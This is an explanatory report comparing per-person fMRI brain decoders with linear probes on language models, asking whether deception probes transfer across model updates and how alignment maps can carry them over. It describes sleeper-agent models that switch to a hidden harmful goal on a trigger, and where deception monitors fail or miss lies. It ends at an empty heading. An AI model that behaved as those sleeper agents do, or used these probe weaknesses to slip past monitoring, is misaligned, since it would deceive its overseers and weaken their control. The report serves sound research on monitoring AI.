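# Lessons from subject-specific brain decoding for probing language models

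## How brain decoders and model probes read a state

Brain decoding predicts what a person perceives or thinks from a recording of their brain activity. Probing applies the same method to an artificial neural network. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as whether a statement is false, from the numbers the network computes while processing a text. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace the technique to brain-imaging work of the 2000s, which several groups carried over to artificial networks around 2016. They define a probe, in both fields, as a supervised model that maps a system's activity onto features defined independently of that system.

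Safety researchers now train probes to detect deception by language models or to flag harmful requests. But developers often update and replace their models, and a probe fitted to one model may not work on its successor. Neuroscientists faced this problem first, because a decoder trained on one person often fails on another. In this report, a "reading" is the output of a decoder or a probe. The term leaves open what that output shows about the brain or the model.

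### Patterns in the brain

Much decoding work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use up oxygen and the brain sends them extra blood, so fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly. The signal peaks five to six seconds after the activity, and outside the primary visual cortex it usually changes by only 0.5% to 1.5%, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, three-dimensional blocks a few millimetres across, and returns one number per voxel every few seconds.

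Older analyses test each voxel separately to see whether it responds more to faces than to houses, while pattern decoding uses the voxels together. Treder (2020) describes the usual calculation in *MVPA-Light*, a guide to software for pattern decoding. The voxel values from one moment form a list of numbers x. The classifier has a list of weights w, one for each voxel, and a constant b. It multiplies each voxel value by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b to get the score w·x + b. A positive score means "face" and a negative score means "house". Training finds weights that give the right answers on examples with known labels.

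The classifier must then be tested on data that was not used to train it. Treder's reanalysis of a well-known dataset, for example, had about 163,700 voxels per person and only 216 brain images of faces and houses. With so many weights and so few examples, a classifier can fit the training images perfectly, including their noise. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* (Hebart, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) describes a common safeguard, which is to train on all but one of a person's scanning runs, test on the run left out, and repeat until each run has been left out once.

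That well-known dataset comes from *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, the 2001 study that popularised the approach. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people in twelve runs each while they looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled nonsense. The team used voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed by category. For each person, they computed the average pattern for every category twice, once from the even-numbered runs and once from the odd-numbered runs, and then compared categories in pairs. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the one for shoes. The comparisons were correct 96% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

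Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94%, when the team removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories. Even using only the small region that responds most to faces, the team could identify the category from the pattern 83% of the time. So the information was spread across the cortex, in weak responses as well as strong ones. The team matched patterns only within each person. Haxby and colleagues wrote that they could not run the same analysis across people because existing methods for warping brains to a common shape were too coarse for such detail.

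### Building a linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an adjustment from the current token and earlier ones and adds it to the vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given input. It corresponds to the list of voxel values in a brain scan.

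The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. A researcher builds a linear probe in four steps.

1. Collect labelled texts. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half with a knowing falsehood and half without. In one typical family, the assistant first gives an answer that is either truthful or deceptive, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. "Yes" after a deceptive answer is a lie, and "yes" after a truthful one is not. The same word therefore appears under both labels, and the probe cannot succeed by recognising it.

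2. Run the model on every text with its weights fixed, and save the activation at the chosen layer and token. The choice of layer matters. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared a layer one fifth of the way up the stack with one two thirds of the way up, and found that the better depth depended on which kind of lie they tested.

3. Find a direction that separates the two groups of activations. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the labels most probable, where the probability of "deceptive" is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). A cruder method needs no search at all: average the deceptive activations, average the honest ones, and take the difference between the two means as w.

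4. Score texts that the probe has not seen.

A real probe uses thousands of numbers per activation, but two are enough to show how the cruder method works. Suppose honest activations average (1, 2) and deceptive ones average (3, 1). Subtracting the honest mean from the deceptive mean gives w = (2, −1), and setting b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the means. A new activation (2.5, 1) then scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the activation as deceptive.

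The usual measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, here a lie, than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and a value well below 0.5 means that the classifier ranks the cases backwards. AUC measures only ranking, but a monitor in use also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. One probe in the tests by Moustafa and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.61 on lies about a secret the model had been told to keep, slightly better than guessing, but caught essentially none of them at its preset threshold.

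### What counts as the same individual

A person in a brain study corresponds to a model, but models come in versions that differ in several ways.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, on a smaller body of text or for a particular behaviour, and people call the result a fine-tune. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes less computation. The adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 16 learns 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Quantization, in its simplest form, stores the same weights with fewer bits each and no new training, which saves memory but introduces small rounding errors. Distillation trains another model, usually a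 smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first. A lineage is a base model together with everything that developers have fine-tuned or distilled from it.

Claims that a reading "generalises" can therefore mean very different things.

| What changes | In a brain study | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The input | New pictures, same person | New texts, same weights |
| The state of the individual | A later scan of the same person | A later checkpoint, a fine-tune or a quantized copy |
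| The individual | Another person | An independently trained model |

A probe can fail on new inputs even if the model hasn't changed. The brain study of 2001 passed a fairly demanding test of new inputs: in data from an earlier experiment, patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs identified line drawings of the same categories in 96% of pairwise comparisons. Deception probes have done worse. Using the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on labelled honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For one kind, fine-tuning taught the model a user's gender, which it then had to keep secret. The other three relied on instructions or context, and the probes' accuracy varied widely among them. At the deeper of the two layers, the logistic probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model was instructed to persuade a user of something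 false about itself. Its AUC was 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, which means it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A new probe, trained on half of those denials and tested on the other half, reached 0.95 using activations at a follow-up question. The lies were therefore separable, but not along the direction the first probe had learned. Researchers need to rule out a change in inputs before they attribute a probe's failure to a model update.

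The next test is whether a decoder still works on the same individual after time or training has changed it. In *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"* (2003), Cox and Savoy trained classifiers separately for each person to tell ten categories of object apart. The classifiers were as accurate across sessions more than a week apart as within a session. The equivalent for a language model is a frozen probe, which a developer applies unchanged after an update. The alternative is a refitted probe, trained again on the new version's activations. Refitting takes labelled data and time, and until it is done the developer has either no monitor or an outdated one.

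Applying a trained decoder or probe to a different individual is harder. An early neuroscience paper, *Training fMRI Classifiers to Detect Cognitive States across Multiple Human Subjects* (Wang, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2003), extended single-person classifiers to people outside the training group. With two unrelated language models, the attempt may not be well defined. If one model's activations have 4,096 numbers and the other's have 5,120, a probe trained on the first has the wrong number of weights for the second. Equal lengths do not help much. Suppose the toy probe above is applied to a second network with the same arrangement of honest and deceptive activations, but with the two coordinates swapped. The second network's average deceptive activation is (1, 3), which scores −3.5, and its average honest one is (2, 1), which scores 0.5. The frozen probe gets both wrong, although the two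 networks' activations contain the same information.

Independently trained networks differ by more than a reshuffling of coordinates. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten classified about equally well, with accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. The study then measured the distances between each network's responses to 1,000 test images. These distances depend little on how the coordinates are arranged, yet in the final layer they shared only 44% of their variance between networks. Agreement was 88% for the average positions of the ten image categories, so most of the disagreement concerned individual images within a category. These were small vision networks, and the figures do not carry over to language models. But the results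 support treating an independently trained model as another person, and treating broad categories as more likely to transfer than fine distinctions.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difference between brain decoding and model probing is in the recording. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that researchers can record every neuron of an artificial network without noise, for as many inputs as they like, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. An fMRI voxel blends the activity of a great many neurons into one delayed and noisy number. When a decoder fails on a second person, the cause may lie in the scanner, in the anatomy or in how that brain encodes the stimulus, and separating these takes work. A probe's failure on a second model is more informative because measurement is not a plausible cause.

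Researchers can also run experiments on models that they cannot run on brains. As Olah notes, they can inspect all of a network's connections and their strengths. They can also switch off single neurons, set them to chosen values or edit the weights. Different laboratories can study the same network. Because a network is easy to copy, researchers can alter one copy and run the same probe on it and on the unaltered original, whereas neuroscientists have no duplicate of a subject from before the experiment.

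A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and a low-rank adapter leaves most of them unchanged. No two brains share a starting point in this sense. A frozen probe may still work after fine-tuning because the model inherited its base model's coordinates, so its success is weak evidence that unrelated models encode anything alike. Distilled models are harder to classify, since they can learn from another model's outputs while starting from their own random weights. On the other hand, a developer may fine-tune a model specifically to change how it handles lies or harmful requests, whereas a person's experiences over a week are rarely meant to change what a decoder reads.

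In one respect, brains are easier to match with each other than language models are, because people share an anatomy. Haxby and colleagues had found in earlier work that the regions responding most to faces, houses or tools are in consistent places from one person to the next. Neuroscientists can therefore make a rough first match between individuals before they fit anything. Two language models trained from different random weights lack this starting point, because neuron 512 in one has no particular relation to neuron 512 in the other.

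Researchers who compare brain decoders with model probes still disagree about what the comparison teaches. One view is that a decoder or probe works only on the individual it was trained on, so each new model needs its own probe. Another is that individuals hold the same content in different coordinates, so one probe could work on many models with a suitable map between them. The most sceptical view is that decoding alone does not reveal content, because a probe can succeed on every model and still track something that merely accompanies the belief or intention it is meant to detect.

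## The view that a reading fits only the individual it was trained on

Neuroscientists usually build a new classifier for each brain because they cannot easily match voxels between people, as Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues explained in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (2011). Some researchers go further and hold that a decoder's weights describe how one brain or network happens to arrange its activity, and mean nothing when applied to any other.

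### Why matching anatomy is not enough

The standard way to compare brains is to warp each scan onto an atlas so that the same folds and landmarks line up. This also aligns large-scale features, such as the regions that respond most to faces or houses. Finer distinctions, such as one animal species against another, seem to depend on how activity varies from one voxel to the next. As of 2011, nobody had reported a pattern of these small variations that was the same across brains. Two people may both have voxels that respond more to lemurs than to monkeys, but in different spots within the same small region. The atlas then pairs voxels that respond to different things, so a classifier trained on one person applies its weights to the wrong voxels in the other.

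Haxby and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a classifier is trained on other people. Ten people looked at pictures of male, female, monkey and dog faces, and of shoes, chairs and houses. Eleven others looked at two species each of insects, birds and primates. The team classified each person's responses twice, once with a classifier trained on that person and once with one trained on the others after anatomical matching.

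| Pictures | Guessing | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people, matched by anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven face and object categories | 14.3% | 63.2% | 44.6% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 68.9% | 37.4% |

The classifiers trained on other people did worse even though they learned from nine or ten brains instead of one. They kept about 62% of the margin above guessing for faces and objects but only about 40% for animal species, as one would expect if distinguishing species depends more on fine-scale patterns.

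The loss in accuracy could also have come from warping blurring the data, rather than from differences in individual layout. *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, which decoded individual fingers from brain activity, includes a control for this. Classifiers trained and tested on the same person were right 94.7% of the time, and 94.0% after the researchers warped that person's data to a standard brain. Classifiers trained on other people's warped data were right only 46.0% of the time. Warping alone barely reduced accuracy, so the loss came from differences between people.

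Anatomical matching works for broad categories. In *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, researchers trained classifiers on eleven people and tested whether they could tell if a twelfth was looking at tools or dwellings. Average accuracy was 0.82, and the classifiers worked reliably in ten of the twelve people. Identifying the particular tool or dwelling was harder, and worked reliably in only eight. In *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2015) classified seven kinds of sound across six people more accurately than chance, but significantly less accurately than within each person. Averaging the responses to different sounds of the same kind improved accuracy across people. So the strict claim that nothing transfers between brains is false, and the evidence supports the view much better for fine distinctions than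 for broad ones.

### Adding other people's data

If people's brains differed only slightly, a decoder trained on scans from several people should work better than one trained on scans from a single person. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (Jalouzot, Thual et al., 2025) tested this with brain scans of eight people listening to stories. The decoder turns a scan into a vector and compares it with the vectors that a language model computes for about 2,000 passages of text. It succeeds if the passage the person was hearing is among the ten closest. Random guessing would succeed well under 1% of the time.

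Three of the eight people had about 13.5 hours of training data each, and decoders trained separately on each of them succeeded 27% of the time on average. The other five had about four hours each, and the average for their decoders was 6%. Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours.

The team set aside the three people's extra hours and trained decoders on every possible combination of the eight participants. Each person had a separate first layer, which could learn to translate that brain's activity into a shared format, and the remaining layers were common to everyone. Pooling participants' data brought at most a marginal gain with a small network, and it lowered accuracy for some people with a large one. The team reported the best combination it had found for each person and group size, which makes these figures generous. In another test, it made no noticeable difference whether the participants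 had heard the same stories or different ones.

Jalouzot and colleagues blame variability between people. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because it never tested one person's trained decoder on someone else. It shows that a few hours of data per person were not enough for this network to learn a useful translation between eight brains. The researchers limit their conclusion to small groups and acknowledge that hundreds of participants, or better alignment methods, might change the result. They also cite other studies in which pooling helped, usually by a little.

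### A decoder that needed cooperation

The best-known evidence for the view comes from a decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. They scanned three people as they listened to 16 hours of stories. For each person, they fitted a model that predicts each voxel's response from the meaning of the words. Given a new scan, the decoder searches for a word sequence whose predicted responses match the recorded ones. It produced text close to the intended meaning about half the time, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet."

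The output was unintelligible for people outside the training data. Participants could also defeat a decoder trained on their own brains by thinking about something else. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, restate the conclusion that researchers need a person's cooperation both to train a decoder and to use it.

This was reassuring for mental privacy, because nobody could secretly read a stranger's thoughts with a decoder trained on someone else's brain, and building one for the stranger would take hours of their willing participation. But the researchers did not expect technical limits to protect people indefinitely. Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining* reports their view that policies to protect mental privacy may be needed as the technology develops.

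By 2024 Tang and Huth could adapt decoders trained on other people to a new person, using much less data from that person. The new person still had to cooperate while providing the data, but a silent film worked as well as a story. Someone might therefore agree to watch a film without realising that the scans would help researchers decode language, so Tang and Huth called for new rights and regulations. A university article, *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025), gives the training time for a new user as one hour instead of 16. Individual differences had protected people partly because each decoder needed many hours of data from the person it was meant to read, and that protection weakens as methods improve.

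Anyone who holds a language model's weights can record its activations on any text, so consent is no obstacle. The decoder's failure on individuals it was not trained on does carry over, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it in artificial networks.

### Why networks have no common axes

In a simplified network, one matrix, A, turns an input x into an activation h = Ax, and the next matrix, B, turns that activation into the output Bh. Let R be any rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If we replace A with RA and B with BRᵀ, the activation becomes Rh, so almost every number in it changes. But the two rotations cancel in the output, BRᵀRh = Bh, so the altered network gives the same output as the original for every input.

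A frozen probe fails after this change, as the toy probe in the previous section did after a swap of coordinates. That probe, with weights (2, −1) and constant −2.5, scores the average deceptive activation, (3, 1), at 2.5 and the average honest one, (1, 2), at −2.5. Rotating the space by a quarter turn moves these averages to (−1, 3) and (−2, 1). The old probe now scores both at −7.5, so it no longer separates them. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way, to (1, 2), restores the scores to 2.5 and −2.5.

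A frozen probe is even less likely to work by luck when there are more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64, compared with 1 for identical directions. A probe moved to a randomly rotated copy of its own network would therefore pick up almost none of the difference it had learned to detect.

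In real language models, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the output, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices that can be adjusted to match. Most models also normalise the activation before each layer reads it. The common version divides by the vector's overall size, which rotation doesn't change, and engineers can fold the remaining scale factors into the next matrix before rotating. Inside a layer, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value, so a rotation would change the output, though the neurons can still be reordered.

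The original and rotated networks behave identically, so they do equally well on the training task, and performance does not favor either one. The random starting weights largely determine which one training produces, so two developers who train the same design on the same text will almost certainly end up with different axes.

### Differences that rotation cannot explain

Rotation preserves the distances between activations, so those distances would match if separately trained networks differed only by a rotation of their axes. Mehrer and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random weights and found that the distances often differed between networks. These differences were about as large as those between networks trained on images with different statistics, and they also appeared with other architectures, training images and distance measures.

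Mehrer's team tried to reduce the differences between the networks with dropout, which switches off random units so that a network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout made the networks more alike but did not remove the differences. With more training, the networks got better at the task, but their internal distances agreed less. The networks agreed far more closely in their early layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a study of monkey visual cortex, cites the team's results for the third layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, where consistency was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

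This is better evidence for the view than the argument from rotation, because it concerns the relations between activations as well as their axes. But most of the disagreement was about individual images, while probes for deception or harmful intent are meant to detect broad categories.

An early safety experiment shows how researchers can work with individual language models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a hidden, harmful goal. They called this switch "defection" and built probes to predict it without using examples of defection. They recorded a model's activations with the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and used the difference to set the probe's direction.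 The resulting probes predicted defection with AUCs above 0.99.

Probes made from the same generic question pairs worked across several base models and triggers. The researchers reused the questions and the procedure but derived the direction afresh from each model's own activations, so the result does not show that a probe trained on one model works on another. Anthropic had also trained the defection into the models on purpose, which may have made it unusually easy to separate from normal behaviour. A model that came to deceive people during ordinary training might not show such a clear difference.

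### A new probe for every model

On this view, a probe's record on one model is no evidence about its accuracy on the next, so developers should train and test a new probe for every model, including an updated one, unless tests show that the old probe still works. After replacing a model, they would have to record new activations, choose a layer again, refit the probe's weights and set a new alarm threshold before relying on the monitor.

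How much work it takes to train a probe for a new model depends on the property. Labels for whether a statement is true stay correct for every model, so a developer can reuse the texts and only has to run the new model on them. Labels for lying may not carry over, because a false answer is a lie only if the model that gave it had the right answer available, and another model may have different information or answer differently. The developer then has to collect and label new transcripts. Rare behaviour is harder still, because a new model may have produced no known examples. Generic question pairs like Anthropic's avoid this problem only if the direction they yield also picks out the real behaviour in the new model.

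The rule can also be stricter than necessary for a fine-tuned model, which may keep its base model's axes. The argument from rotation applies to networks that started from different random weights, not to every new version of the same network.

### Different coordinates or different content

Defenders of a shared code accept most of these failures but dispute what they mean. Their best example is the rotated network, which holds exactly the same information as the original and behaves identically, yet the frozen probe fails on it. So the failure of a probe or decoder on a new individual cannot by itself show that the individual represents anything differently.

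Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Hyperalignment* that the information in a set of brain patterns lies in how similar the patterns are to one another. These relations stay the same when the axes are rotated, and they are highly similar across people. The group concludes that brains share content but differ in where they encode it. When researchers matched people by their responses to the same film instead of by anatomy, the accuracy of identifying short film segments from other people's brain activity rose from 1.0% to 13.7%, where guessing would give less than 0.1%. In the 2011 experiment, the same kind of matching made classifiers trained on other people as accurate as those trained on the person being tested.

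Much of the difference between people in those experiments therefore came from mismatched coordinates. This explains less about the image classifiers, because their internal distances differed and rotation doesn't change distances. A map that also stretches some directions and shrinks others might remove part of that disagreement, but the more flexible a map is, the more it can create a match that wasn't there.

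## The view that individuals hold the same content in different coordinates

Haxby and colleagues expect a decoder trained on one person's brain to fail on another's, because in their view people share only the geometry of their response patterns. If one person's response to a lemur is closer to their response to a monkey than to their response to a duck, the same should be true of another person. Haxby and colleagues consider the responses of individual voxels secondary, and these may differ from brain to brain. They compare this to language, where two sentences can have the same meaning with different words and grammar.

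If individuals hold the same content in different coordinates, a map that only rotates one person's axes should make decoders trained on other people work on that person's data. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this "bridging" two systems, as opposed to measuring how similar they are. Representational similarity analysis only measures similarity, by comparing the distances among responses. Researchers need a bridge to transfer a decoder between people, because a similarity score doesn't tell them which weight belongs to which voxel.

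### Building a common space

Hyperalignment, the group's family of methods for mapping between individuals' coordinates, starts with data from people who have all experienced the same stimuli. In the 2011 experiment, Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The data for each person i form a matrix B_i, with one row for each of 2,205 moments in the film and one column for each voxel. The rows match across people because everyone watched the same film, but the same column refers to a different piece of tissue in each brain.

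The researchers then look for a matrix R_i for each person that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the entries of B_iR_i and those of the group mean, M = (1/N) Σ B_iR_i. They allow only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data and preserve all distances between patterns. Without this restriction, the best solution would be useless because setting every R_i to zero makes everyone's data identical.

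The maps depend on the mean and the mean depends on the maps, so the calculation takes several passes.

1. Rotate the second person's matrix to fit the first person's, and average the two. Rotate the third person's matrix to fit that average, and continue until everyone has joined.
2. Rotate each person's matrix to fit the average from the first pass, then compute a new average.
3. Fit each R_i once more, to the new average, and keep it.

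The researchers can then multiply any new scan of the same person by R_i and give it to a classifier trained on other people. To test this, they fitted the maps on one half of the film and had the classifier pick out an 18-second stretch of the other half from more than 1,000 others. It was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% when they matched brains by anatomy. The maps fitted on the film also closed the gap in the picture experiments, where classifiers trained on other people scored 63.9% on faces and objects and 68.0% on animal species. In the finger-movement study, *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, hyperalignment raised accuracy across people from 46.0% to 88.8%.

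### Finding the best rotation

Mathematicians call each of these fits an orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Let the rows of A and B hold two systems' responses to the same inputs, in the same order. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖BR − A‖², the sum of squared differences. Rotation doesn't change the size of B, so multiplying out gives

‖BR − A‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀA).

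Only the last term depends on R. The trace in it is the sum of the dot products of matching rows of BR and A, so the best R makes matching responses point in the same direction as much as possible.

The singular value decomposition factors BᵀA into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace becomes tr(ΣQ), with Q = VᵀRᵀU. Since Q is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when Q is the identity matrix, which gives R = UVᵀ.

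Suppose two systems each have activations made up of two numbers. System A represents a true statement as (1, 0), a false one as (−1, 0), a harmful request as (0, 1) and a harmless one as (0, −1). System B has the same points rotated by 90°.

| Input | System A | System B | B after the correct map | B after the mirror-image map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
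| False statement | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Harmful request | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Harmless request | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The probe w = (1, 0) separates true from false in A, with scores of 1 and −1. In B, it scores both statements 0, which is no better than guessing. The two systems use the same four points and differ only in which input maps to which point. Someone who compared the two sets of points without knowing which inputs produced them would find no difference to correct.

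A researcher can repair the probe without labeling the inputs as true, false or harmful, as long as they know which activations came from the same text. Here BᵀA has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). Both its singular values are 2, so dividing by 2 gives R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R maps any activation (x, y) of B to (y, −x). The true statement's activation moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and A's probe correctly gives it a score of 1. Alternatively, the researcher can leave B's activations unchanged and use Rw = (0, 1) as the probe for B.

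If the researcher has only the two statements to fit the map, BᵀA has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and one singular value is zero. The data don't determine the sign of the other axis, so two maps fit perfectly. One is the correct map, and the other is a reflection that turns (x, y) into (y, x). The truth probe works under either map, but a probe for harmful requests, (0, 1), gives the wrong answer every time under the reflection, with an AUC of 0.

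Forbidding reflections would fix this example but not the general problem, because a pure rotation can flip two undetermined axes at once. A thousand paired texts determine at most a thousand directions of an activation with 4,096 numbers, and the solution is arbitrary in the rest. The inputs used for alignment must therefore vary the content that the probe is meant to read. A developer who aligned two models on recipes and weather reports would have little reason to trust a deception probe transferred with that map, even if the map matched the recipes well.

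### Why a film worked better than pictures

The same problem appears in real brains. Haxby and colleagues fitted new maps using only responses to still pictures, then tried to use them to identify stretches of the film. For the ten people who had seen pictures of faces and objects, accuracy was 17.6%, compared with 65.8% using maps fitted on the film. For the eleven who had seen pictures of animals, it was 28.3%, compared with 74.9%.

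The narrow maps still did well on the kind of picture used to fit them. They reached 76.2% on animal species, compared with 68.0% for the film maps. A good result on material like the alignment inputs is therefore poor evidence that a map works on other material.

The inputs used to fit the maps don't have to include the items a decoder will later classify. The researchers removed every moment of the film that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds that followed, and fitted the maps again. Accuracy on the animal species fell only from 67.6% to 67.1%, so the relevant features must have varied enough in the rest of the film. This is mildly encouraging for transferring a deception probe to another model, since real examples of deception are scarce. But the only way to know whether a substitute set of texts is varied enough is to test the probe on some real cases.

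### Maps that can stretch

Aligning two brains with a rotation means assuming that every direction in one has a counterpart of the same size in the other. Recordings are noisy and people differ, so many researchers also allow the map to change distances.

The shared response model describes everyone's data with a small number of common responses, k, which the researcher chooses in advance. Person i's data, B_i, is approximated by SW_iᵀ. The matrix S contains the time courses of the k responses during the film and is the same for everyone, while W_i contains person i's voxel pattern for each response. Haxby and colleagues note that reducing the dimensions distorts the geometry but seems to filter out noise. The model is still in use, for example in *Cross-Subject Semantic Decoding with Shared-Space Alignment for Generalized Neural Representation Learning* (2026). Its drawback is that anything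 that doesn't fit the common responses, including anything peculiar to one person, is treated as noise.

Ridge regression constrains the map even less. It predicts each voxel in the target brain as a weighted sum of all the voxels in the source brain. If X holds the source responses and Y the target responses, it finds the W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖². The second term penalises large weights, which limits the influence of noise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The map can stretch some directions, shrink others and drop those that don't help predict the target responses.

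In *Through their eyes*, Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi (2023) trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures from one person's brain activity, using 8,859 pictures. They then mapped three other people's activity onto that person's, using 952 pictures that all four had seen. They compared ridge regression, a Procrustes map and anatomical matching as ways to do this mapping, and ridge regression gave the best reconstructions. They estimated that alignment could cut a new person's scanning time by 90%.

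The comparison favours ridge regression because the team calculated the scores on the same 952 pictures it had used to fit the maps, and ridge regression is freer to fit the peculiarities of those pictures. The team kept only 30 pictures out of both the decoder's training and the alignment, and it compared those by eye. Haxby and colleagues report that methods that mostly preserve distances tend to do better on new data, although relaxing the restriction slightly can help.

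No map makes people's brains identical, and hyperalignment's developers don't claim that theirs does. Hyperalignment made the differences between people smaller but more consistent. In 82% of the small regions tested, the pattern of who differed from whom held up better across independent data than it did after anatomical matching. The remaining differences also better predicted traits such as general intelligence. Mismatched coordinates had been hiding real differences in what people's brains encode, so the claim that individuals hold the same content can only be approximately true.

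### Carrying a language decoder to another person

Tang and Huth's language decoder is a harder test because it has to produce running text instead of choosing from a list. In a 2024 study, they treated each of three people in turn as the new person and used the other two as references. They trained the reference decoders on ten hours of stories. Using responses to other stories or to silent films, they fitted linear models that predict each voxel in a reference brain from the new person's voxels. When the new person heard a fresh story, the researchers used these models to convert the responses into each reference brain's format, ran both reference decoders and combined their predictions.

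The scores measured how close the output's meaning came to the words of the story. Transferred decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when aligned using 70 minutes of stories, and 8.3 when aligned using 70 minutes of silent film. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3. The transferred decoders kept more than half of that margin above chance with less than an eighth as much data from that person, and they scored higher than decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount. However, their text was less precise and less consistent, and the sample was tiny.

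The result for silent films is more interesting for this view because the films contained almost no language, so the maps cannot have depended on matching responses to words. They must have relied on features that films and stories share, presumably the people, places and events in them. The inputs used for alignment can apparently differ in form from the inputs the decoder is later used on, as long as the same kinds of content vary in both.

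Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used the same idea in the opposite direction, to predict brain activity from words. One matrix, β, predicts the reference voxels from features of the words, and another, γ, predicts the new person's voxels from the reference voxels. Their product, βγ, predicts the new person's voxels from the word features. In tests on four people, these combined models were more accurate than models fitted only to the same amount of the new person's data, even with more than three hours of data. Adding a second reference person helped more than adding a third.

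Electrodes implanted in the brain give a much cleaner signal than fMRI. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a network trained on the two largest sets of speech recordings from such implants. For each dataset and each day of recording, the network learns a separate affine transformation, Ax + b, which can rotate, stretch and shift the signals into a common space. All later layers are the same for everyone. The network matched or beat decoders trained on one person, and adapting it to a new person took only a linear transformation or brief fine-tuning. The separate transformations for each day also allow for coordinates that shift within one person.

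The review *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) describes another system, trained on pooled recordings from six people with paralysis from stroke or the motor neuron disease ALS as they tried to speak. Joint training cut word errors by 51.1% on average compared with single-person decoders. A user left out of the training needed fewer than 200 sentences to reach an error rate below 7%. These gains are much larger than the marginal ones Jalouzot and colleagues found with fMRI. The cleaner signal may explain part of the difference. The task is also narrower, since a decoder for attempted speech has to tell apart a few dozen speech sounds instead of an open-ended range of meanings.

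### Decoding people the network has never seen

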